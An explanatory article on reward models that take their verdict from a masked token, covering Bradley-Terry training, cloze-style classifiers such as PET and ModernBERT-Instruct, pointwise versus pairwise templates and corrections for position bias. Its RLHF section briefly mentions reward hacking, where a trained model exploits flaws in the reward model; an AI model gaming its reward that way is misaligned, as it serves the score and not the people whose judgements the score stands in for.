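# Reward models that answer a template question with a masked token

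## What a reward model is and what a masked token is

A reward model is a model that scores a language model's responses, or picks the better of two, as a stand-in for human judgement. Developers build reward models because people cannot read and rate every response that a language model produces. They collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model to reproduce them, and then use its output in place of further human judgements. Most reward models are language models in which developers have replaced the layer that predicts words with a layer that outputs a single number. A less common design keeps the word-predicting layer. The developer phrases the judgement as a sentence with a gap, such as "The better option is choice [MASK]", and takes the verdict from the probabilities that the model gives to the words that could fill the gap.

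### A preference pair

Both designs usually learn from preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person has marked as better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a short example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. The prompt is "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered "As of my last update, Cyril Ramaphosa is the President of South Africa", and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The person reasonably preferred GPT-4's answer, since Zuma left office in 2018.

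The label doesn't record why the answer was preferred, though. GPT-4's answer is correct, but it is also longer, more polite and more cautious, and a reward model that learned to favour any of those properties would get this pair right. People also disagree about which answer is better, which is why Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, put the accuracy ceiling of some older preference test sets at 60 to 70%.

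### What the scores are for

Reward models are best known for their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Liu and colleagues describe in three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good human-written responses. Then they train a reward model on preference pairs, partly because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Finally, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the adjusted model close to its starting point. Without it, training can drift towards responses that exploit flaws in the reward model, a failure called reward hacking.

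*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, puts the reward-model stage last so that the optimisation has less time to find such flaws. The stage used an off-the-shelf reward model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The win rate rose from 38.56% to 52.97% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a test in which another language model judges the answers against an older GPT-4's.

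Best-of-N sampling uses the scores without any further training. The language model writes N responses to one prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user receives the response with the highest score. If the candidates were the two answers about South Africa, a good reward model would give the higher score to the one that names Ramaphosa. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that a properly tuned version is optimal for achieving a high win rate, under fairly mild conditions on the quality of both models. Tuning matters because a small N leaves few responses to choose from, while a large N, as *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) explains, concentrates the selection on improbable responses that happen to score well.

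Developers also filter training data this way. *Helios* (2025), which presents a language model for the energy sector, ranks candidate answers with a reward model and keeps the top few for further training. *FineInstructions* (2026) similarly uses a small judge model to grade each question and answer from 1 to 5, and keeps only those graded 4 or higher.

RLHF uses the reward model only during training, but best-of-N sampling uses it to score every candidate for every user, for as long as the service runs. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) gives this recurring computation as the reason to look for reward models far smaller than the usual ones. It is also the main practical argument for the fill-in-the-gap design, because models that are good at filling gaps tend to be small.

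### The usual design: one number per response

A language model turns a text into lists of numbers called hidden states, one for each position in the text. The hidden state at the end of the text can serve as a summary of the whole, and in the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA it has 4,096 entries. The usual reward model multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results to get one number, the score $r$. The layer that holds these weights is called a classification head, even though it outputs a score here and not a class. Its weights start out untrained. Lambert describes this architecture as the default in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF.

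No person ever supplied the "true" score of an answer, so training has to get by with the comparisons. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects the two. It sets the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the further A's score rises above B's, the closer the probability comes to 1. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the human's actual choice:

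$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small over all pairs. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) writes the same loss as $\log(1 + e^{r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}})$.

If the Ramaphosa answer in the South African pair gets an invented score of 1.2 and the Zuma answer gets −0.3, the difference is 1.5, the probability of the human's choice is $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, and the loss is about 0.20. If the two scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference has size $1 - P$, where $P$ is the probability of the human's choice, so its size is 0.82 for the wrongly ordered pair and only 0.18 for the correctly ordered one. A smaller slope changes the weights less, so pairs that the model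 already orders correctly and with confidence have little effect on it.

Adding 10 to both scores would not change the result of this calculation, because it uses only the difference between them. A single score therefore has no meaning on its own, as scores from real reward models show. *Rufus-Air* ran its reward model on several public preference datasets. In Arena Human Preference, the preferred responses averaged 17.06 and the rejected ones 12.08. In HH-RLHF, the averages were −4.23 and −8.41. The preferred responses in HH-RLHF thus scored far below the *rejected* ones in the Arena data, and *Rufus-Air* warns against comparing scores across datasets.

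The standard test of a reward model uses only the order of its scores. In RewardBench, a public test collection, Lambert and colleagues score the chosen and rejected responses separately and count a win when the chosen one scores higher. Accuracy is the share of wins, and guessing gives 50%. This measure is convenient, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) caution in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that accuracy on such pairs may not predict how well a reward model does in best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning.

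### Tokens, softmax and two kinds of language model

The other design needs a closer look at the part that the usual one throws away. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The models that Askell and colleagues trained, for instance, had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. For a position in the text, the language-modelling head (the pretrained output layer) gives every token in the vocabulary a score $z$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

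$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}},$$

where $v$ is the token in question and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The Bradley-Terry formula is the same function with only two scores in it.

A next-token model, such as Llama or GPT, continues a text from left to right, predicting each token from only the text before it. A masked language model, such as BERT or its successor ModernBERT, learns by filling in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. The masked token, written [MASK], is the placeholder for a hidden token. In the sentence "The [MASK] of South Africa is Cyril Ramaphosa", a next-token model would have to predict the missing word from "The" alone, and almost any noun could follow. A masked model can also use the rest of the sentence, which leaves few candidates besides "president".

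Next-token models are the natural choice for writing long texts, and nearly all well-known chatbots use them. For judging a finished text, access to the text on both sides of each token could be an advantage, even when the masked token comes at the very end and everything relevant is to its left. In a masked model, the hidden states of the first response can depend on the second response and on the wording of the question after it, whereas a next-token model computes them only from the text up to that point. Pan argues that this two-way access gives richer internal representations. Experiments are needed to determine whether the richer representations make up for the small size of most masked models.

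### The same pair as a fill-in-the-gap question

To judge the South African pair in this way, a developer places it in a template, the fixed text around the prompt and the responses. With the layout and one of the opening lines from Pan, the input looks roughly like this:

> Which response is more correct?
> Do you know who the South African president is?
> Choice 0: Jacob Zuma
> Choice 1: As of my last update, Cyril Ramaphosa is the President…
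> The better option is choice [MASK]

The opening line is the instruction prefix, which states the criterion. The tokens "0" and "1" are the label words, each of which stands for a verdict. The model processes the whole text once, and its language-modelling head scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the gap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "1" gets a score of 7 and "0" a score of 5. After the softmax, "1" might have a probability of 0.69 and "0" a probability of 0.09, with the remaining 0.22 scattered over tokens that are no verdict at all, such as "A" or "two". The developer can ignore these and compare the two label words alone:

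$$P(\text{"1"}) = \frac{e^{7}}{e^{7} + e^{5}} = \sigma(7 - 5) \approx 0.88.$$

The Ramaphosa answer wins with a probability of 88%. The two scores differ by 2, which is the log-odds of the verdict, the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities of winning.

Training can then raise the probability of the right label word. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.13 here. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same loss for next-token models that name the better response with a label such as A or B. In form, this is very close to Bradley-Terry, with the scores of two words in place of the scores of two responses. One advantage is that nothing has to be trained from scratch, because the language-modelling head has already learned from a great deal of text what kind of word belongs in a sentence like the last line of the template.

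The drawback is that the probabilities describe only the comparison, so neither response gets a score of its own. The order of the responses can also affect the result. In the usual design, order cannot matter because the model scores each response separately. With this template, the model recomputes everything when the two responses are swapped, and 88% for "1" is not guaranteed to become 88% for "0". A template can also hold a single response and a Yes/No gap. *Better Language Model-Based Judging Reward Modeling through Scaling Comprehension Boundaries* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score.

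Early evidence on how well masked reward models work is mixed. Pan reports that masked models with 400 million parameters come close to a reward model 175 times their size on reasoning and safety questions, but not on ordinary conversation. Ning and colleagues found that plain masked reward models mostly did worse than next-token ones, and matched or beat them only when the input included a written explanation.

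It is also unclear how much the template's wording matters. A classification head needs no instruction prefix, but here someone has to choose one, along with the label words and the closing sentence. Pan used an automatic search to choose the prefix together with the other training settings. For reasoning questions, the search selected "Which response is more correct?" for the larger model and "Select the best response." for the smaller one. Because the search varied several settings at once, and Pan left separate tests of each to later work, this result could reflect a real sensitivity to wording or chance.

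## Turning a masked language model into a classifier

The fill-in-the-gap design predates its use in reward models. *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) developed it to train text classifiers from very few labelled examples, in a method called Pattern-Exploiting Training (PET). Earlier researchers had obtained answers from pretrained language models by giving them a suitable sentence to complete, without further training. PET also trains the model on such sentences.

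One of their examples shows why the sentence matters. Suppose that "This was the best pizza I've ever had" has label 1 and "You can get better sushi for half the price" has label 2. The label of "Pizza was average. Not worth the price." could be 1, if the labels separate pizza from sushi, or 2, if they separate reviews that mention prices from reviews that don't. A short description of the task would show which label is right. A sentence with a gap can include that description, whereas a new classification head receives only the labels.

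### Template, label words and loss

In PET, the template turns any input $x$ into a text $P(x)$ with exactly one masked token, and a mapping $v$ assigns each label $l$ its label word $v(l)$. Schick and Schütze call the template a pattern and the mapping a verbalizer. No two labels may share a word, since that word would then fit both.

For restaurant reviews with one to five stars, one of their templates is the review followed by "All in all, it was [MASK]." The label words, from one star to five, are "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great". If $M(w \mid P(x))$ is the score that the language-modelling head gives to word $w$ at the gap, the probability of a label is

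$$q(l \mid x) = \frac{e^{M(v(l) \mid P(x))}}{\sum_{l'} e^{M(v(l') \mid P(x))}},$$

where the sum runs over the labels only. The training loss is again the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability.

If the head gives the five words scores of 4, 6, 5, 3 and 1 for the review of the average pizza, the softmax over them gives "bad" a probability of 0.64, "okay" 0.24, "terrible" 0.09 and the other two very little. If the customer gave two stars, the loss is about 0.44. Other words, such as "overpriced", don't count, so training only has to teach the model how to rank the five, not which words are answers.

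With so few examples, training can also damage what the model learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Schick and Schütze guard against it by continuing ordinary mask filling on unlabelled text. The combined loss is

$$L = (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\text{labels}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{mask filling}}, \qquad \alpha = 10^{-4}.$$

The weight is small because the mask-filling loss is typically much larger than the other loss. Adding the mask-filling loss helped greatly with 10 labelled examples. With more examples, it mattered less and sometimes lowered accuracy.

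In the original PET, Schick and Schütze train a separate model for each of several templates, because nobody can tell in advance which template will work best. They use all of these models to label a large collection of unlabelled texts. They then train a final model on those labels, and this model, which has an ordinary classification head, is the one that goes into use.

With only a new head and 10 labelled examples, RoBERTa-large, a masked model with 355 million parameters, scored 21.1% on the five-star task, about what guessing would give. PET, also with 10 examples, scored 52.9%. On a task with ten topics, the new head scored 10.1% and PET scored 63.8%. With 1,000 examples, PET's lead shrank to about 2 points on both tasks (64.8% against 63.0%, and 72.7% against 70.5%). It was still 12 points ahead (85.3% against 73.1%) on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from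 another, contradicts it or does neither.

PET used unlabelled text and several models, so these figures overstate what the masked token itself contributes. But even the worst single template, without help from the other models, scored 39.6% on the five-star task with 10 examples, which accounts for most of the advantage over the new head.

### Why the old head needs fewer labels

Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, give the usual explanation in terms of parameters. A hidden state in RoBERTa-large has 1,024 entries, so a new head for two labels brings in 2,048 weights with random starting values, and 32 labelled examples are not much to fit them with. The language-modelling head brings in none. It computes the score of a label word as

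$$M(v(l) \mid P(x)) = \mathbf{w}_{v(l)} \cdot \mathbf{h}_{\text{[MASK]}},$$

where $\mathbf{h}_{\text{[MASK]}}$ is the hidden state at the gap and $\mathbf{w}_{v(l)}$ is the list of weights that pretraining produced for that word. For a film review with the label words "great" and "terrible", the log-odds of a positive verdict are therefore

$$(\mathbf{w}_{\text{great}} - \mathbf{w}_{\text{terrible}}) \cdot \mathbf{h}_{\text{[MASK]}}.$$

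This is a weighted sum of hidden-state entries, just as in a classification head, so the advantage must come from the weights' starting values. Pretraining has already adjusted the hidden state at a gap to match the weights of words that fit there. The difference between the weights for "great" and "terrible" should therefore separate contexts that suit one word from contexts that suit the other, at least to some degree, before the model is trained on any labelled reviews.

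With 16 examples per label, Gao and colleagues measured 92.7% accuracy on film reviews when the model predicted "great" or "terrible" at the mask, against 81.4% with a new classification head. On SNLI, a sentence-pair task much like MNLI, accuracy was 77.2% with the mask and 48.4% with a new head. These runs used no unlabelled text and no group of teacher models, so they are clearer evidence for the masked-token method than the PET results.

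Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, asked how many labelled examples the template saves. They trained RoBERTa-large with a new head and with a template on eight tasks, using from 10 examples to the full dataset, for a total of 1,892 training runs. If the new head needs 1,000 examples to reach some accuracy and the template needs 700, the template is worth 300 examples at that accuracy. They averaged this saving over the range of accuracies that both approaches reached.

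The template did better than the head on seven of the eight tasks. Its advantage was equivalent to about 3,500 examples on MNLI, 750 on yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and 280 on a small entailment task (RTE). On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the template did worse by the equivalent of about 420 examples. The comparison slightly favours templates because it uses the best of several templates for each task but only one kind of head. This probably doesn't matter much, since the differences between templates were mostly smaller than those between repeated runs.

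Le Scao and Rush also tested whether the benefit comes from the meaning of the label words, by replacing words such as "yes" and "no" with random first names. On CB, which has only 250 examples, the template's advantage over a new head fell from 90 examples to 12. On MNLI it hardly changed, at about 3,350 examples. With enough data, it seems, the model can learn that a particular name stands for "yes", and the rest of the template still helps. Pretrained word weights therefore explain the advantage best on very small datasets. On large ones, something else about the template must produce it, and Le Scao and Rush leave the mechanism to later work.

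Needing 3,500 fewer examples also matters less on a dataset like MNLI, which has 392,702. A developer with a few hundred preference pairs has good reason to reuse the old head, but with hundreds of thousands of pairs, the accuracy gain could be too small to notice. None of these experiments used preference pairs, though, and results from tasks like judging film reviews may not carry over to judging which of two answers is better.

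### A general-purpose recipe from 2025

A PET model learns one task with one set of label words. In *It's All in The [MASK]*, Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025) instead trained a masked model to answer many kinds of questions by filling in the gap, much as developers train chatbots to follow instructions. Their model, ModernBERT-Large-Instruct, starts from the 395-million-parameter ModernBERT-Large.

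The training data come from FLAN, a collection of hundreds of older datasets rewritten as instructions with answers. Of its 396 million examples, 120 million have single-token answers. Clavié and colleagues held out several datasets for testing and capped the number of examples from any one dataset, which left 20 million. Newer instruction collections were mostly unsuitable because they are meant for training chat assistants and so have long answers.

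In each training example, the model receives the full instruction with only the answer token masked, and learns to predict that token. An anchor token directly before the mask marks the next position as the place for the final answer. The anchor is a spare entry in ModernBERT's vocabulary that had no meaning before this training. Apart from the anchor, Clavié and colleagues added no templates of their own for training, since FLAN already phrases its tasks in many ways. At test time, the input consists of a short instruction, the text or question, the list of possible answers, and a last line that ends with the anchor and the mask. For a multiple-choice question, the label words are the letters of the options.

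Like Schick and Schütze, they worried about forgetting, so they planned to use ordinary mask filling for 20% of the examples, with 30% of the tokens hidden. But a labelling bug made the mask symbol itself the "correct" answer for every hidden token in these examples, instead of the original word. The model quickly learned to give this answer whenever a text had many gaps, and the loss on these examples dropped to a low level and stayed there.

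The faulty version, which included dummy examples, scored higher than the corrected version on both MMLU, which has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and MMLU-Pro, a harder set with ten options. Training on answer tokens alone gave 37.07% on MMLU and 13.15% on MMLU-Pro. Adding correct mask filling raised these scores to 41.83% and 14.74%, while the version with dummy examples reached 43.06% and 17.16%. The dummy examples therefore improved MMLU by about 6 points over answer-token training alone, but correct mask filling also improved it by nearly 5.

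The result held across several random seeds, so it is unlikely to be luck. Clavié and colleagues suggest that the dummy examples act as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. This is hard to reconcile with the low loss, since examples with a low loss barely change the weights. The effect may also be of limited use for reward models. In a few trials, the dummy examples did not help when the model was then trained for one specific task, as a reward model is when it trains on preference pairs.

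The finished model did well for its size on questions it wasn't specifically trained for. It scored 43.06% on MMLU, compared with 35.8% for SmolLM2-360M, a next-token model of similar size, and 45.83% for Llama 3.2 1B, which is more than twice as large. But 43% on four-option questions still reflects modest knowledge, and a judge needs knowledge. If a reward model hasn't learned who the South African president is, it can prefer the right answer to that question only by its style.

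### The old head against a new one, with plenty of data

Clavié and colleagues also compared the two kinds of head after full training on seven standard classification tasks. ModernBERT-Large used a new classification head, while ModernBERT-Large-Instruct answered by predicting the masked token.

| Task | New classification head | Masked token |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (sentence pairs) | 90.80 | 91.03 |
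| Yahoo! Answers (ten topics) | 77.75 | 77.88 |
| 20 Newsgroups (twenty topics) | 73.96 | 73.96 |
| AG News (four topics) | 95.34 | 95.24 |
| SST-2 (film reviews, two levels) | 97.10 | 96.22 |
| IMDB (film reviews, two levels) | 96.52 | 97.20 |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five levels) | 59.28 | 61.13 |
| **Average** | **84.39** | **84.67** |

The 0.28-point difference in the averages is weak evidence that either method is better. It comes almost entirely from SST-5, and without that task the averages differ by 0.01. The comparison also doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, so it is unclear whether a second attempt would have reversed the order. Two of the scores for the new head (MNLI and SST-2) come from the original ModernBERT paper, and the remaining runs covered only a few learning rates and training lengths.

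The two models also differed in their earlier training. The masked-token model had seen 20 million instruction examples and the model with the new head had not, so even a clear win could have come from those examples rather than the choice of head. A fair test would also include ModernBERT-Large-Instruct with a new classification head.

The table suggests that using the masked token does not noticeably reduce accuracy when labels are plentiful, which agrees with the shrinking gap in the PET experiments. A developer with a large preference dataset would then choose between the heads for other reasons, such as a template's ability to let one model judge by several criteria.

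### Keeping the options apart

On MMLU-Pro, an older masked model did better than ModernBERT-Large-Instruct, with 18.83% against 17.16%. This model is UniMC, from *Zero-Shot Learners for Natural Language Understanding via a Unified Multiple Choice Perspective* (2022), and it has 235 million parameters. It also reads its answer from masked tokens, but it has one gap for each option. The gap stands directly before the option, and the label words are "yes" and "no". To choose among the options, UniMC takes the score of "yes" at every gap and applies a softmax over them:

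$$P(\text{option } i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad z_i = \text{score of "yes" at gap } i.$$

UniMC also restricts attention, the mechanism by which a model uses information from some positions in a text to compute the hidden state at another. It sets the attention between tokens of different options to zero, so the hidden states of one option do not depend directly on the wording of the others. All options can still attend to the question and the passage.

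In the ablation, UniMC averaged 78.0% with this attention mask alone and 78.6% when it also used modified position and segment numbering. With only the numbering changes it averaged 39.1%, barely above the 38.4% of random guessing. The ablation has no run without either change, so the new numbering might be what lowers the score once the mask is gone. ModernBERT-Large-Instruct performs well enough when all options can attend to one another, which suggests that the mask is useful but not essential. Clavié and colleagues nevertheless think that the mask explains UniMC's lead on MMLU-Pro, and they want to try it with a newer encoder.

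In a reward model, this design could prevent the order of two responses from affecting the verdict. If the responses could not attend to each other and had the same position numbers, nothing in the input would mark one as the first. But the model could no longer compare them word by word, which is a main reason for showing it both at once. UniMC's experiments cover sentence pairs, topics, sentiment and common sense, and do not show which effect would be larger for preference pairs.

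### One token, and often a meaningless one

Everything described so far assumes that the verdict fits into one token. A masked model fills all gaps in a single pass, and the number of gaps indicates how long the answer should be. Clavié and colleagues feared that training with several gaps would push the model towards the longest possible answer, so they used only one. This rules out any label word that the tokenizer splits into several tokens, even if it describes the verdict well.

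*BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) shows a way around the limit. DeBERTa, a masked model from 2020, can write longer text without extra training if one appends mask tokens to the input, keeps the prediction for the first, appends more and repeats. But each new token then needs its own pass through the model, and Clavié and colleagues report that the ability appears only in models with at least 900 million parameters, so a small judge would lose much of its efficiency. A preference pair requires only a "0" or "1", so the limit doesn't affect a bare verdict. However, a small masked model can't write out its reasons before it decides. If an explanation would help, another model has to supply it.

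Label words such as "0", "1", "A" and "B" have a different weakness. The model learns a good deal of relevant meaning for "great" during pretraining, but "1" has no relevant meaning until the template ties it to the second response. The experiment with first names suggests that this matters a lot when labelled examples are scarce and little when they are plentiful. How much the choice of label words shifts a verdict is a separate question that also involves the rest of the wording.

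*Rethinking Visual Prompt Learning as Masked Visual Token Modeling* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) lists several attempts to replace hand-picked words, including a trainable artificial token for each label and a learned vector that the model compares with the hidden state at the masked token. Both remove the guesswork of choosing words, but they bring back weights that have to be learned from labelled data, which makes the method close to a classification head on the masked token.

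### Which encoder to start from

Masked models are also called encoders because they usually output hidden states rather than new text. They differ a lot in how well they answer questions by filling in a masked token. Clavié and colleagues repeated their instruction training with two other encoders. On MMLU, ModernBERT-Large scored 43.06%, GTE-en-MLM-Large 36.69% and RoBERTa-Large 33.11%. GTE has a modern architecture but was trained on a narrower range of text, while RoBERTa's architecture and training data are both older. Since GTE beat RoBERTa by less than 4 points and ModernBERT beat GTE by more than 6, Clavié and colleagues conclude that large and varied pretraining data matter most, and architecture somewhat less.

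This is plausible, but a comparison of three encoders that differ in many ways can't prove it. It doesn't separate the variety of the training data from the amount, for example. ModernBERT was trained on 2 trillion tokens of English, according to *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026). RoBERTa's poor results here also come from questions it wasn't specifically trained to answer. Schick and Schütze, Gao and colleagues, and Le Scao and Rush got good results from the same encoder with labelled examples for the task, which a reward model also gets.

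A more basic problem with some strong encoders is that they have no pretrained language-modelling head to reuse, which removes the reason for the masked-token design. *DeBERTaV3* (He, Gao and Chen, 2021) replaced mask filling with replaced-token detection, in which a small generator fills gaps in a text with plausible words and a larger discriminator decides whether each token is original or a replacement. Only the discriminator is used for other tasks after pretraining, and it was never trained to score the vocabulary for a gap. DeBERTaV3 is still excellent with a new classification head, and the large version averaged 91.37% on the GLUE collection of language tasks, 1.37 points more than the original DeBERTa. *ModernELECTRA* (2026) brings replaced-token detection to new compact encoders and combines it with a reconstruction task, so a developer should check what kind of output layer such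 a model has before writing a template for it.

Several other encoders from the ModernBERT family are available in 2026. The most relevant for English is Ettin, a set of paired encoders and next-token models. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026), which trains Icelandic encoders of the same sizes, notes that Ettin's encoders with 150 and 400 million parameters have the same shape as ModernBERT-base and ModernBERT-large. Ettin's largest models have 1 billion parameters. Clavié and colleagues knew of no masked model that large with recent training data when they wrote their paper, and they expected their recipe to work better on one. Comparing the two models in each pair could also help separate the effect of two-way access from the effects of size and data.

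The encoder mmBERT covers more than 1,800 languages, according to *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which presents a Turkish encoder. *moBERTo* (2026) adapts ModernBERT-base to Portuguese by training it on about 60 billion more tokens, about 3% of the original 2 trillion. For a language with less text, adapting an existing encoder therefore seems to need less training than building a new one.

Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, adapted ModernBERT to biomedical text by using next-token prediction for most of the extra training and then returning to mask filling for a short final phase. Compared with mask filling throughout, this raised the average score by 0.3 to 0.8 points on English biomedical tasks and by 1.2 to 2.8 points on French ones. Because the last phase is mask filling, the resulting model should still be able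 to answer a template question with a masked token. However, the gains come from classification and from finding terms in text, and may not carry over to a reward model's verdicts.

ModernBERT accepts 8,192 tokens, while many older encoders stop at 512, which is often too few for a prompt with two full responses. But an encoder may not make use of all the text it accepts. In one test, Touchent and de la Clergerie inserted a made-up medical fact into documents of different lengths and checked whether a single summary hidden state revealed that the fact was there. On this yes/no question, where guessing gives 50%, the accuracy of the encoder trained only with mask filling fell from 57% at 512 tokens to 43% at 8,192. The encoder with the next-token phase averaged 62%. These encoders had no training for the test, whereas a reward model would learn to look for what matters in its inputs. Still,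 the masked token at the end of a template has to combine information from all the text before it in much the same way, and a template with two responses has roughly twice as much text as a template with one.

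## Asking about one response or about two

Pan uses a pairwise template, with two responses in the input, and Ning and colleagues use a pointwise template, with one.

| | Pairwise (Pan) | Pointwise (Ning and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in the input | Two | One |
| Question | "The better option is choice [MASK]" | "and the answer is correct? [M](Yes/No)?" |
| Label words | 0 and 1 | Yes and No |
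| Result | Probability that one response beats the other | Score for one response |
| Training label | Which response is better | Whether this response is good |

As in the South African example, each verdict depends only on the difference between the scores $z$ of the two label words. If response A is choice 0 and response B is choice 1, the pairwise verdict and the pointwise verdict on A are

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(z_0 - z_1), \qquad P(\text{Yes} \mid A) = \sigma(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}).$$

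Preference pairs fit the pairwise template directly. The developer puts the preferred response in either slot and trains the model to predict the matching digit. The pointwise template needs a label for each response, which a preference pair doesn't contain. Ning and colleagues create these labels by splitting every pair into two training examples, labeling the preferred response "Yes" and the rejected one "No".

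Splitting a pair into separately labeled responses changes what the label means. One of their example prompts asks for a "hot" picture of a pop singer. A long refusal that points the user to sources on sexual health is labeled "Yes", while the refusal "Sorry, I cannot assist it" is labeled "No", though it is only less helpful, not incorrect. A middling response could also be preferred in one pair and rejected in another, which would give the model contradictory labels for the same text. A developer can avoid this by keeping the pair together in training and putting the difference between the two responses' log-odds into the Bradley-Terry loss. However, a pointwise template can also learn from single ratings, such as a thumbs up or down, which a pairwise template can't use.

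Scoring responses separately and comparing them directly can give quite different impressions of how much they differ. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two OpenAI models as judges on 29 pairs of good answers. Each model compared every pair 50 times and also scored each answer 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10. The average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yet the comparisons usually had a clear winner, and on average only 13.6% of the verdicts disagreed with the majority. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice exaggerates differences that hardly exist. But both sets of answers averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room on the scale for their scores to differ. The comparisons may therefore also have reflected real differences that the scores did not show.

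### Position bias and swapping the order

A pairwise model may favour a response because of where it stands in the template. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave chatbots 1,120 answer pairs, each in both orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent for 76.2% of the pairs with Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% with Qwen-3-4B-Instruct and 25.3% with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. The direction of the bias isn't predictable, since some of the fifteen judges in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) favoured one position and some the other. Pan reports no swap test, so it is unclear how strong the bias is in a masked reward model.

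Suppose that a model gives response A log-odds of 1.0 when A is choice 0, and −0.2 when the responses are swapped. A developer who used only the original order would give A a probability of $\sigma(1.0) \approx 0.73$. In the swapped order, the probability is 0.45. Now assume that the bias is additive, meaning that it adds a fixed amount $b$ to the log-odds of whichever response is choice 0. If $s$ is the model's preference for A without this bias, then

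$$s + b = 1.0, \qquad s - b = -0.2.$$

Half the sum of the two readings is $s = 0.4$, and half their difference is $b = 0.6$. The corrected probability for A is $\sigma(0.4) \approx 0.60$. The bias $b$ includes any general tendency to predict the word "0", because that word always refers to the same slot.

Statisticians added order effects of this kind to the Bradley-Terry model in 1977, as Cai, Fan and colleagues note in *DIAL* (2026). *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under this assumption, readings in both orders are necessary and sufficient to separate preference from bias. A single reading of 1.0 fits a preference of 1.0 with no bias just as well as a preference of −1.0 with a bias of 2.0. The judges in the paper's experiments return only a verdict, so estimating their bias takes many swapped pairs. A masked model gives the log-odds directly, so two readings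 are enough.

According to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), developers often use a cruder rule for chatbots, running the judge in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts disagree. In the example, A wins in one order and B in the other, so this rule would discard the slight preference for A.

Averaging the two probabilities keeps that preference and gives A 0.59, almost the same as the corrected 0.60. The error is much larger when the bias is stronger. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *OSCAR* that, for responses of nearly equal quality, averaging multiplies the log-odds by about $1 - D^2$. Here $D$ is the judge's probability of picking choice 0 minus its probability of picking choice 1 when both responses are equally good. A bias of 0.6 makes $D$ about 0.29 and the factor 0.92. If the judge picks choice 0 in 90% of such cases, $D$ is 0.8 and averaging leaves only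 about 36% of the log-odds. The average still favours the same response as the corrected log-odds, so the shrinkage matters only if the developer uses the size of the preference, for instance to combine many comparisons.

Two readings can't show whether the bias is additive, since some $s$ and $b$ will fit any two numbers. The bias isn't additive if the advantage of being choice 0 depends on which response is there. Suppose A is long, B is short, and a long choice 0 draws attention away from choice 1. The advantage might then be 1.0 for A but only 0.2 for B. A model with no preference between the responses would produce the readings in the example, 1.0 and −0.2, and the correction would wrongly yield a preference of 0.4 for A.

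The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is most pronounced when the responses are close in quality. This is consistent with the assumption that the bias is constant, because a bias of 0.6 can reverse a verdict only if the preference is weaker than 0.6, and in close pairs it usually is.

A developer can also correct for bias without swapping every pair. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) estimates one bias for all pairs from the average probability the judge gives the response in one position. Over many randomly ordered pairs, this average should be close to 0.5. If it is 0.65 for choice 0, the bias is roughly the log-odds of 0.65, or 0.62, and the developer subtracts that amount from each reading. This takes half as many readings as swapping every pair, but it requires the bias to be the same for every pair.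 Cai and colleagues cite evidence that sensitivity to order varies with the task and the difficulty of the comparison, so a shared correction will be too large for some pairs and too small for others.

Training can also reduce the bias. *JudgeLM* (2023) argues that judging twice doubles the time without making the judge more reliable, so it adds swapped copies of the pairs to the training data. With Pan's template, each preference pair would appear once with "0" as the right answer and once with "1". This removes any benefit of learning to favour a position, though a swap test after training is still a sensible check.

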